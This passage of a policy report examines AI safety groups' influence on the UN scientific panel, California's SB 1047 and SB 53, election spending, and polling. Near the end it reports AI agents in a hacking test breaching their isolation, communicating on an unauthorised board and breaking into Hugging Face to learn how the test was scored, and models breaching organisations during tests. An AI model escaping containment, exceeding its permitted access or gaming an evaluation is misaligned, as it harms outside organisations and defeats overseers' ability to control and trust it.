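| Research | "Targeted research" on gaps in countries' skills and resources | Existing research only |
| Membership | 20 experts chosen by the Secretary-General, with 40 advisers elected by the Assembly | 40 experts recommended by the Secretary-General and appointed by the Assembly |
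| Staff | A UN secretariat | Secretariat support within existing resources |
| Military AI | No explicit exclusion | Excluded |

The loss of early warnings matters most to AI safety groups, because companies can release several generations of models between annual reports. The panel can still publish thematic briefs when it thinks they are needed, and it can hardly describe risks without mentioning capabilities. But it has no explicit duty to warn governments when a new danger appears.

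The panel may not study military AI, the subject that first brought the Future of Life Institute to the UN. This exclusion, which negotiators made explicit in June, also makes it awkward for the panel to study systems with both civilian and military uses, such as a model that is good at hacking.

Governments also removed a step towards firmer rules. The June draft included a request for consultations on a separate resolution about AI governance. Governments had dropped it by 17 July, according to *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, from CADE, a project that follows digital diplomacy. Under the final text, the chairs of the second dialogue, due in New York in 2027, will instead seek "common understandings" among governments.

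Some changes weakened the panel, but others strengthened it. The UN General Assembly draft of 4 June only encouraged candidates to declare conflicts of interest and left out working groups. The final version requires the declarations and restores the groups. The drafts don't show which countries asked for each change.

### Whose design won?

On 2 May the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published a detailed alternative, *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*. It built on the March draft, with a council of 40 member states, a committee of 15 to 20 technical experts and four working groups. The council would approve reports by consensus if possible and otherwise by a two-thirds majority. Negotiators were already on their fourth reading, and in the next draft, thirteen days later, they replaced the two committees with a single panel of 40. This panel was the same size as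 the council in the Oxford proposal but had a different role.

Business did somewhat better. In ICC (2025), the International Chamber of Commerce asked for the panel to summarise existing knowledge and do no research of its own, and it got this. It also asked negotiators to describe the dialogue as being for "governments and all relevant stakeholders", and the resolution uses almost the same words. Neither is clear evidence of the ICC's influence, because the IPCC does no original research either, and the ICC took the phrase from the Compact, which governments had already accepted. The final text also omits "model biases", which the ICC wanted struck from the panel's mandate, and provides for an open call for candidates, as the ICC had asked. It does not mention intellectual property, another of the ICC's requests.

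The safety groups wanted an international scientific body and got one, but governments removed several features that would have helped it give timely warnings about frontier AI. No public document shows that a think tank kept any particular clause in or out.

### The forty

Governments adopted the resolution without a vote, but when the Assembly appointed the 40 members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and the United States and Paraguay voted against.

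The panel's members include Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel peace laureate. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. This rule makes it difficult for AI safety think tanks to gain many seats, since most are in Britain and the United States, whose nationals can hold at most four seats between them. It also makes the panel more varied than any earlier expert group these think tanks had joined.

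Oweke argues in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the panel will be useful only if it combines independence and expertise with political legitimacy. Bengio's other report is freer to concentrate on advanced AI, but countries that were not at Bletchley have less reason to regard it as theirs.

### Two days in July

The panel first met on 3 March 2026, only four months before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Some think tanks had offered advice before the panel met. In January, *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026), written with funding from Norway, proposed an agenda and a structure for the dialogue. In February, ambassadors, experts, companies and civil society groups discussed both new bodies for two hours in New York, according to the UN Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy*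 (2026).

The dialogue was open to all 193 member states, as well as companies, academics and civil society. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes discussions about the widening gap between the countries that have advanced chips and models, chiefly the United States and China, and everyone else. This was likely to be the main subject because the resolution makes supporting development and closing digital divides the dialogue's overall aim, with "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI as one of seven topics beneath it.

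On the first afternoon, the Red Cross federation and a Geneva partner hosted the launch of a proposed global compact on extreme risks on the sidelines of the meeting. ICT4Peace's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence Between the United States, China* (2026) lists speakers including Jody Williams, who won the Nobel peace prize for her campaign against landmines, and the heads of the anti-nuclear group ICAN and the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai. They brought experience of winning treaties, which most AI safety groups lack.

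The dialogue's two chairs write a summary that governments do not negotiate. A think tank can therefore get an idea into the summary more easily than into a resolution, but governments can also ignore the summary more easily.

### The call for red lines

The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), The Future Society and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI wanted more than discussion, and organised the Global Call for AI Red Lines. Ressa announced it on 22 September 2025, as leaders gathered for the General Assembly. More than 200 people signed at first, including Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, former heads of state and some employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

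They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do and what people must never do with it, and to enforce the agreement. Their examples included giving AI control of nuclear weapons and letting systems copy themselves without human approval, but they left the final list to governments. Leaving the list open made it easier to collect signatures, much as the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement had in 2023, but it postponed the hardest arguments.

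No government seems to have formally adopted the call. Two days after its launch, the American representative Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected centralised control and global governance of AI by international bodies. The leaders' declaration in New Delhi five months later contained no red lines. In the autumn of 2026, Andy Burnham proposed four international "guardrails" that came closer to the call, but he had other reasons for proposing them.

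### Company heads at the Security Council

The Security Council can make decisions that bind every member state, but any of its five permanent members can veto them. At its first meeting on AI, in July 2023, the outside speakers were Jack Clark of Anthropic and the Chinese scientist Zeng Yi. In December 2024 they were Yann LeCun, then at Meta, and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford. Bengio and another Stanford researcher, Yejin Choi, spoke in September 2025.

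On 23 September 2026 Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic addressed the UN Security Council. The Associated Press reported that they described AI as a potential risk to everyone. Safety groups had spent years trying to convince diplomats to take such warnings seriously, and the heads of two AI companies were now making them too.

This helps the groups' cause more than it helps their standing. A company head can tell the Council what the latest models do, which most think tanks know only from outside, but he can also recommend rules that his own company would find easy to follow. None of the outside speakers at the three earlier meetings came from an AI safety think tank, so the Council had heard little from policy specialists with no model to sell.

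### Who can afford to come

Groups from richer countries find it easier to work with the UN. An organisation with an office in Geneva can meet delegates every week, while one in Nairobi or Dhaka has to pay for flights and visas to attend a two-day meeting. Global Partners Digital advises groups that cannot travel to send written submissions, but the written stage for the 2025 resolution ended early. Nearly all the AI safety groups in these negotiations were based in Europe or the United States, and several had wealthy donors.

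Critics also object to such groups' agenda. CADE's *Global Digital Justice Forum urges rights-based, independent and inclusive design* reports that the forum, a coalition with many members in developing countries, wanted AI talks linked to existing UN work on human rights, labour and the environment. The forum feared that AI would otherwise deepen global divides. Speakers at the Johannesburg T20 later raised similar objections to rich countries' priorities.

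The UN has addressed part of the complaint. The panel must have balanced geographical representation, each pair of chairs includes someone from a developing country, and donors can pay for participants' travel if they disclose the contributions. The Simon Institute's free courses help missions that cannot hire their own specialists, but whoever designs a course also decides which risks get priority. This would be less of a problem if missions could choose among several teachers, including some from their own regions.

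### Texts that bind no one

The UN's texts on AI are not binding, and governments take a long time to agree on them. Tech Policy Press' *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* quotes a speaker in Geneva who responded to criticism of the UN's slowness by conceding that agreement among 193 states is "almost impossible". Nabil (2025), in *How the UN Can Play a Constructive but Limited Role*, advised the negotiators to keep the UN's role in AI governance small. Kerry and colleagues expect little deep cooperation between the US and China at the UN. The two countries supported each other's General Assembly resolutions on AI in 2024, but their direct cooperation was narrow and mostly concerned the danger of accidental conflict.

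Mishra and Manger (2025) argue in *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part* that agreement among all members was an achievement at a time when states agree on so little. Non-binding texts can also lead to binding ones, as the OECD's definition of AI did. The IPCC, which has never had the power to limit emissions, published its first report in 1990. Governments signed a climate convention two years later, and negotiators have used the IPCC's findings ever since.

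The landmine ban is another precedent for campaigners. When talks under the same weapons convention in Geneva failed to produce a ban in 1996, governments that supported one negotiated a treaty elsewhere and finished it the next year. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but the treaty led many other countries to destroy their stocks. A frontier AI treaty without the United States and China would achieve much less, because their companies build most of the leading models.

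## Why did they turn to state laws and elections?

Congress held dozens of hearings on AI after ChatGPT's release but passed no law on frontier models, and the UN could not bind companies at all. American states could bind them, and a state legislature can pass a bill within months. California's has unusual reach because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there. By the time AI safety groups took a major bill to California in 2024, some companies and investors had organised against such rules. The two sides later fought over who should regulate AI, and then over congressional elections.

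### The opposition organises

In 2023 OpenAI was the best-known company voice in Washington, and it asked for regulation. By May 2024 Politico was reporting that lobbyists opposed to the safety groups had gained the upper hand. IBM wanted government to regulate uses of AI, such as hiring, rather than the models themselves. Meta gave away its Llama models and did not want to be held responsible for what others did with them. Nvidia, which hired its first in-house lobbyists in 2024, sells the chips that licences and export controls would restrict. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argued that heavy rules would protect the biggest companies from the start-ups it invests in. Groups funded by the industrialist Charles Koch's network objected more generally to government control of technology.

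The number of organisations lobbying on AI tripled in 2023 and reached 774 in 2025, according to an OpenSecrets analysis in Truthout's *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying*. Many, including arms manufacturers seeking contracts, wanted something other than weaker rules.

Figures for individual companies are more informative. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) puts spending on federal lobbying by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million between July and September 2026, nearly 60 per cent more than a year earlier. The three have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. But Anthropic has often lobbied for stricter rules, so the total does not measure opposition to regulation.

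### California's SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047. In California, a bill's "sponsors" are the outside organisations that propose it or help to write it. SB 1047's sponsors were the CAIS Action Fund, the youth-led group Encode Justice (now Encode) and Economic Security Action California, a progressive economic policy group. Because their role was public, there is much better evidence that safety groups helped to shape its text than there is for the EU's AI Act or Biden's executive order.

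The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ operations, the computing threshold in Biden's order. It also covered some expensive modifications of such models. In the version the legislature passed, developers would have had to:

- write a safety plan and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a cyberattack on infrastructure that does at least $500 million of damage
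- be able to shut down every copy of the model they controlled
- hire an independent auditor each year from 2026
- report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours
- let employees report dangers without punishment

Wiener had already weakened the bill. The earlier text required "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause critical harm, created a new state agency for frontier models and made it perjury to lie to that agency. In August he dropped all three and made it harder for the attorney general to sue before any harm occurred. Anthropic, which had asked for several of these changes, then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

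OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz still opposed the bill. They argued that a developer cannot foresee everything people will do with a model, especially one that anyone can download and alter. Wiener's supporters replied that the bill required reasonable care, not perfect foresight, and that the shutdown duty did not extend to copies outside the developer's control. But a company might have stopped publishing its models rather than let a court decide what was reasonable. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford feared this would hurt universities and small companies, which were exempt under the $100 million threshold but relied on larger firms' models.

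OpenAI also said that the subject belonged to Congress. Nancy Pelosi and other members of Congress from California opposed the state bill too, although Congress was not close to passing a comparable one. Others attacked a sponsor's motives because Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, had co-founded a company that tests AI models and might have gained from compulsory audits. He gave up his shares that July.

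Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and several unions backed the bill, and it passed both chambers comfortably. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He wrote that a law limited to the largest models could give people "a false sense of security", because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Taken literally, this argument supported a broader law, which hardly any of the bill's corporate opponents wanted. Newsom also had political reasons for a veto, because much of his state's largest industry and several senior Democrats opposed the bill.

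### What survived in later laws

Newsom asked Li and two other experts to advise him on what to do next. Their June 2025 report favoured incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and openness about safety practices. Wiener wrote a new bill along these lines, SB 53. Encode and Economic Security Action California were sponsors again, and the Secure AI Project, a newer safety group, replaced the CAIS Action Fund. Newsom signed the bill exactly a year after his veto.

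In New York, Assemblyman Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes got the RAISE Act through the legislature in June 2025. That version would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law in December only after legislators agreed to drop the prohibition and bring most of the text close to California's law.

| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | SB 53, signed 2025 | RAISE Act, as agreed with Hochul |
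|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Required | Published, and the company must follow it | Published, and the company must follow it |
| Duty to take reasonable care against critical harm | Yes | No | No |
| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | No | No |
| Yearly independent audit | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
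| Largest fine for a first violation | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training | $1 million | $1 million |

A developer that had spent $500 million on computing for a model could have owed a $50 million fine under SB 1047, fifty times the maximum under SB 53.

The safety groups gained two laws by giving up most of the provisions that would have limited developers' choices. Under both, a company largely writes its own standard and must then follow it, much as companies had promised in Seoul in 2024. This is still stronger than a voluntary pledge, because a state can now fine a company that ignores its published plan. Illinois legislators also took up a frontier AI bill, SB 315.

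### Who should make the rules?

Instead of fighting these laws state by state, companies that disliked them could lobby Congress to pre-empt them by passing a federal law that blocked states from making or enforcing their own rules. In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws into their budget bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), Encode and other safety groups campaigned against it, and so did child-safety campaigners, unions, Republican governors and most state attorneys general. Republican senator Marsha Blackburn negotiated a five-year version, then changed her mind and proposed removing the moratorium. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The size of the margin suggests that the moratorium would have been removed even without the safety groups' help.

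A second attempt, through the annual defence bill, failed that autumn. On 11 December President Trump directed the Justice Department, by executive order, to challenge state AI laws in court. He also threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws his administration considered burdensome. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so in March 2026 the White House published a framework asking Congress to do it. Build American AI, a nonprofit on the industry side, urged Congress to adopt the framework, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog's Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered*.

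Later in 2026 two House members, Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte, published a draft of nearly 300 pages called the Great American AI Act, which offered the safety groups a bargain. As Leicht describes it in *The Flood*, Congress would turn the most ambitious state rules on frontier AI into federal law, make them easier to enforce, and strengthen and fund the federal centre that tests AI models. In exchange, states would lose many of their powers over AI development.

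Prominent safety groups rejected the draft, and ARI ran advertisements against Trahan. One ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children. Leicht, who liked the draft, complains that the advertisements ignored its safety provisions and linked pre-emption to school shootings.

He attributes the rejection to two choices. ARI and its allies expect public concern and new state laws to bring them a better offer, and they depend on the coalition that defeated the moratorium. Most members of that coalition would lose from this trade. A child-safety group, for example, has little reason to give up state laws on chatbots in exchange for federal rules about biological weapons.

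Whether they were right depends mostly on how long it takes for AI to become much more dangerous. If that takes many years, waiting does little harm and may produce a stronger law, but if it takes two, a modest federal law now could do more good than a better one in 2029. Leicht concedes that the draft was unlikely to pass anyway, but he worries that other politicians will have learned that proposing a compromise gets them attacked.

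The companies also disagreed over state laws. Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants only federal regulation, while Anthropic supports state laws like California's and New York's. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called federal pre-emption "too blunt", according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026).

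### Where think tanks end

Election spending drew in organisations that are not think tanks. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited money on elections, but may not give money to candidates or coordinate with them. In August 2025 several technology investors and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched one called Leading the Future. It supports candidates who favour light, nationwide rules, backing Democrats through Think Big and Republicans through American Mission. Meta set up a separate super PAC, partly to counter state regulation, according to *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025).

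Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, founded a rival network called Public First. Its central organisation, Public First Action, is a 501(c)(4), so it does not have to name its donors. It passes money to three super PACs: Public First; Jobs and Democracy, which supports Democrats; and Defending Our Values, which supports Republicans.

Charities such as the Center for AI Safety may not take part in elections, and neither GovAI nor CSET backs candidates. But legally separate groups can still share leaders. Carson, who helped found a group that spends money to elect members of Congress, is also president of ARI, which lobbies Congress on AI.

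The structure also hides donors. Transformer calculated early in the campaign that at least $5.5 million of the three super PACs' money had come from people whom Public First Action would not name. Leading the Future listed all its own donors, but it gives money to Build American AI, which does not disclose its donors. The secrecy is awkward for a network that lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue. Michael Cohen, who had warned British MPs in 2023 that superhuman AI could kill everyone, gave $500,000 openly and saw nothing unusual in the arrangement.

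Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reported on 30 September that the group had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Anthropic stipulated that its money should not pay for election campaigns. This restriction matters less than it seems to, because the group can spend Anthropic's money on polling and issue advertising and save other donors' money for elections.

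### How much did each side spend?

The published totals differ because they count different things. The largest comes from *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) by the Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for limits on money in politics. On 29 September, the Center put donations by AI developers, executives and investors at over $180 million. That figure counts what donors gave rather than what the groups spent. It includes Anthropic's gifts, so it would be wrong to quote it as money against regulation.

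*AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reported on 14 October that AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million. The total includes gifts from researchers at AI companies and money from Guardrails Alliance, which is backed by technology workers and campaigns against candidates who take the industry's money.

Three later counts cover both sides. UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* reports CNBC's analysis of Federal Election Commission (FEC) filings. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) uses a tracker based on FEC reports of independent spending, mostly advertising. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* uses a total for Public First that the group itself provided.

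| Count | Up to | For light federal rules | For stricter rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| UA.News, from CNBC | 20 October | About $34 million | About $39 million |
| Gage | 6 November | $27.9 million | $44.4 million |
| NDTV Profit | After the election | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |

Gage's later figure for the industry side is lower than CNBC's, so they must have sorted some groups or payments differently. CNBC's total of $78.5 million is also more than its parts add up to. But in all three counts, the side that wanted stricter rules spent more. That contradicts Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group campaigning for AI safeguards and told POGO in October that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

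Neither side came close to the biggest spenders. According to NDTV Profit, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake, spent $166 million and Elon Musk more than $445 million.

### The race for one seat in Manhattan

Leading the Future copied its approach from Fairshake, which had spent heavily in 2024 against candidates sceptical of cryptocurrency and scared others into silence. Its first target was Alex Bores, who was running for Congress in New York's 12th district. Weigel (2025) judged in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* that the attack had failed, because Bores was far from the front of a crowded field until the industry made him famous.

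Think Big eventually spent $8.3 million against Bores, and Jobs and Democracy spent about $15 million for him. He lost the 23 June primary to Micah Lasher, by 35 per cent to 39. Since Jobs and Democracy outspent Think Big by nearly two to one, it is hard to attribute his loss to the industry's money alone. It is also unclear how he would have done if neither network had got involved.

The industry may have lost more from the race than it gained. OpenAI employees protested, and Brockman backed out of giving Leading the Future a second $25 million. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the group had named, said in October that he would not give again. Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5 per cent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to closely contested general-election races. He thinks the Bores race and anger about data centres led the industry to make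 its involvement less visible.

The networks did not always act as supporters and opponents of regulation. AP's *Cryptocurrency and AI industries tested their influence in Illinois* (2026) reports that in the state's March primaries, both networks opposed progressives who wanted relatively heavy rules. In one House race, Think Big spent about $1 million for Jesse Jackson Jr., and Jobs and Democracy spent about as much against him. Neither network said much about AI in its advertising there.

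### Results in November

Forty-one of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won seats in Congress on 3 November, with two races still undecided when NDTV Profit reported. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates won. These win rates, 85 and 59 per cent, are a poor measure of which network was more effective, because many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats. Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* had reported in March that Leading the Future was backing likely winners while Public First put its money into close races.

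Party affiliation explains much of the rest. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and Gage finds that the Democrats Public First backed won in the main general-election races, while most of the Republicans it backed lost. Guardrails Alliance and an allied group, Tomorrow Together, can cite the defeat of all ten candidates they opposed in November, including one they both targeted. But nine of the ten were Republicans, and it was a very bad year for the party. A fairer test would compare each candidate with others of the same party in similar districts.

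AI mattered to voters, and two-thirds of those in the NBC exit poll said it would do society more harm than good. But much of the anger was about jobs and about data centres, which voters opposed in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. The safety groups benefited from this public mood but had only partly created it.

The new House will include Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, and Manny Rutinel, who helped to write Colorado's AI law. Public First had given $3 million to a committee supporting Wiener, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Wiener will be able to propose federal rules, but a bill needs 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, and Leading the Future needs only enough allies to block one. However, it cannot rely on the candidates it helped. It spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, Florida's governor-elect,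 who later came out for state AI rules that its donors oppose.

### Could the money discredit the cause?

Leicht welcomes political spending but thinks it could go badly wrong. Employees of AI companies were about to become very rich as their employers listed on the stock market, and many wanted to spend their money on AI safety. Washington had only a few organisations ready to take it, and most followed the same strategy. If large sums flow through a few visible groups, he argues, opponents will organise, voters will grow suspicious and candidates may avoid the subject. He says some candidates have already done so after the industry's high-profile spending.

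Leading the Future's experience supports his argument, since its spending made Bores better known and embarrassed its own donors. Spending by the safety side could backfire too. Curi reports that Trump's allies have begun attacking Anthropic and safety advocates linked to effective altruism. Some Democrats were also angry that Guardrails Alliance campaigned against fellow Democrats, which they feared could help Republicans who were less likely to regulate AI. In California, the group helped defeat Representative Jimmy Gomez, though it did so by backing another Democrat.

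Donors on the safety side answer that staying out would be worse. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund and belongs to New York's effective altruism community, told Curi that he started giving after he saw what Leading the Future was doing. He did not want politicians to keep quiet for fear of a rich opponent, as many had over cryptocurrency in 2024. Colin McGlynn of Demand Progress Action, a progressive group, would rather there were no such super PACs. But he told The New Republic, for its article *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?*, that since the courts allow them, he prefers that some of the money favour regulation.

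Their case is persuasive for countering intimidation but less so for passing laws. A legislator who fears an $8 million advertising campaign needs to know that somebody will pay for a reply, but passing a law takes votes from people whom no donor has frightened or helped. Leicht proposes funding more organisations, with different allies and views on pre-emption, so that a politician who disagrees with ARI can still find support for a safety bill.

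In July, Public First announced a $15 million project to win over conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). Most of the Republicans it backed in close races then lost, and it will need support from other Republicans to reach 60 votes in the Senate.

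## Was it the groups or events that moved governments?

Government interest in advanced AI has jumped twice, first after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and again after AI agents broke into real companies' systems in the summer of 2026. AI safety groups caused neither event, but both times politicians became much more eager to hear from them. If governments would have done the same things anyway, the groups deserve little credit for what followed.

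### Three explanations

ChatGPT may have changed policy by itself, because millions of voters tried it and politicians would have had to respond even if no safety group existed. Alternatively, the groups may have persuaded governments through letters, briefings and people working inside government. Or their work may have mattered mainly after ChatGPT drew attention to AI, because they had plans and trained people ready when officials needed both. The political scientist John Kingdon described this pattern in 1984. Advocates keep a solution ready and wait for a policy window, a short period when an issue has enough attention for policy to change.

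The explanations predict different things:

| Explanation | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT | Content of new rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events alone | Few results for the groups | Governments act whether or not safety groups are active | Whatever the public has noticed, such as deepfakes |
| The groups | Results wherever they have access | More action where the groups are strong | Catastrophic risk, often in the groups' words |
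| Preparation | Plans and recruits, but few binding rules | Fastest action where a plan is ready | Older proposals reappear |

Some policies came before ChatGPT, so its release could not have prompted them. The Biden administration issued its chip controls in October 2022, and by November EU officials had added duties for general-purpose AI to the Council's version of the AI Act.

The groups cannot explain most of what came afterwards. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports that American state legislators introduced 191 bills on AI in 2023, more than five times as many as the year before, and that 14 became law. Arizona, Minnesota and Texas legislated on police use of AI, six states limited profiling, and three dealt with generative AI and deepfakes in political advertising, none of which was a main subject for the safety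 groups.

Several cases fit the explanation that public attention led governments to act on earlier preparation. The UN Secretary-General published a plan for an advisory body on AI in 2020 but appointed its members only in October 2023. Britain could staff its AI taskforce within months because a few groups already had people who knew how to test frontier models. But such cases are weak evidence, since someone has nearly always proposed a policy before a government adopts it. A fair test must also include proposals that failed despite the attention. Licensing for AI developers and an international AI agency both had prominent supporters in 2023, but Congress did not enact licensing and the UN did not create the agency.

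The events and the groups are also partly connected. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* claims that Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* partly motivated the founding of OpenAI. If so, an early warning about AI helped create the company whose product, ChatGPT, later made governments pay attention.

### A survey on either side of ChatGPT

CivicPulse, a nonprofit that polls officials for researchers, questioned random samples of elected officials from American counties, municipalities and townships. It reached 524 in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023, and asked both samples the same questions. Three of the study's four authors have ties to GovAI, one of the groups whose influence is in question, though they do not credit it with any of the change. The largest changes were these:

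| Answer | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
| – Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| – Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |

The share of Republicans in the sample grew from 55 to 59 per cent, so a more liberal sample does not explain the increase in support for regulation. The increase also remained statistically significant when the researchers accounted for party, age, education and the kind of place each official served.

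Hatz and colleagues found no significant difference between the two years on 32 more specific questions about AI's effects between 2025 and 2050 and about particular policies. The large swing on the question about 2100 calls for some caution, because they left that question out of these tests and also used it to measure the result of an experiment within the survey.

Perhaps officials came to want rules without forming a clearer idea of which rules. That would fit the preparation explanation, since a politician who wants some kind of law is likely to be receptive to someone who has drafted one. But the survey was also worse at detecting changes in support for specific policies, because each official saw only five of the fifteen, leaving about 170 answers per policy in each year. By a rough calculation, support for a policy had to change by about 11 points to stand out from chance, compared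 with about 6 points for the general question.

None of the fifteen policies specifically concerned frontier models, so the survey cannot show whether officials had taken up the safety groups' ideas. The closest was regulation to ensure that AI systems in use are safe, robust and fair, which 72 per cent of respondents supported across the two years. Local officials also have little power over AI companies. Most of those surveyed did not expect to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and more than half felt too poorly informed to do so.

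The survey can't separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of the campaigning that followed it, either. Between the two rounds, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and the Future of Life Institute published its letter calling for a pause. Sam Altman's Senate testimony and the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction both came in May 2023, around the time of the second round. Any of these could have changed officials' minds, and Hatz and colleagues acknowledge they can't rule out other influences. They also questioned different people each year, so they couldn't track how any individual's opinion changed.

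Another round in February 2023, after ChatGPT but before the letters, would have helped, as would asking officials whether they had heard of the letters. Even then the causes would overlap, since newspapers probably gave the letters so much space only because ChatGPT had already interested their readers.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

By early 2026, public discussion of AI catastrophe had faded. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), a podcast page from March, describes people as having "moved on" from the fears of 2023 and using AI for work, school and children's birthday parties.

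That July, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, could hack. It meant to isolate about 1,200 of them from one another, but METR reported in August that they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. Between 11 and 13 July, about 700 of them helped break into Hugging Face. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out.

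Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three organisations during tests. In September, one of its researchers, Jacob Coxon, resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone.

The Democratic pollster David Shor found that AI's importance to voters grew as much in one week as in the whole previous year, according to the newsletter thezvi, whose author thinks AI is advancing too fast. In the same research, 64 per cent thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. But AI was still only 22nd of 39 issues in Shor's ranking, about level with crime.

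Non-partisan polling also shows that AI was a secondary issue for voters. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), published in October, found that 44 per cent of registered voters called AI very important to their vote, compared with 84 per cent for the economy. AI ranked eleventh of sixteen issues. Among supporters of Democratic candidates, 54 per cent called it very important, against 34 per cent of those supporting Republicans.

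An NBC exit poll in November seems to show more concern. More than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). But the poll asked about the two together, and many voters may have been thinking of local data centres. Pew Research Center found that 61 per cent dislike political leaders who support building data centres nearby, while 8 per cent like such leaders.

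Fear for jobs is another possible cause. Gallup found that 27 per cent of workers worry about technology making their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year (Saad, 2026, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*). Pew Research Center surveyed 5,062 adults between 28 September and 4 October and found that half were very concerned about AI's role in the economy (*Cost Concerns Dominate as Public’s Economic Ratings Turn More Negative*, 2026). A slow rise in worry about work would not explain the sudden jump that Shor describes, but it could explain much of the earlier concern.

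### Six members of Congress and an open door

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had long struggled to get lawmakers' attention. According to an account in the magazine Intelligencer, cited by thezvi, he went to Washington that autumn to see one representative, and about six came through the room with basic questions such as how much time was left. He thought they were asking for the first time. Soares has a strong reason to stress that politicians are listening, because he co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book that argues for halting the development of superintelligence. His account is evidence that he had access to lawmakers, but it doesn't show how any of them would vote.

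According to the same newsletter, the book convinced Representative Greg Casar of the danger before the break-in. In September, he and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced their bill to ban superintelligence. If the account is right, this is a good example of preparation, because the book had already persuaded Casar when the incident made others willing to listen to him. But the newsletter's author is sympathetic, and Casar might have backed such a bill after July without having read anything.

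More attention did not quickly produce a law. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate in September but warned that regulation might take a while. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), House Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation two weeks later, as AI executives visited the White House. President Trump and the companies agreed on voluntary measures, and Trump encouraged what AP calls "self-policing".

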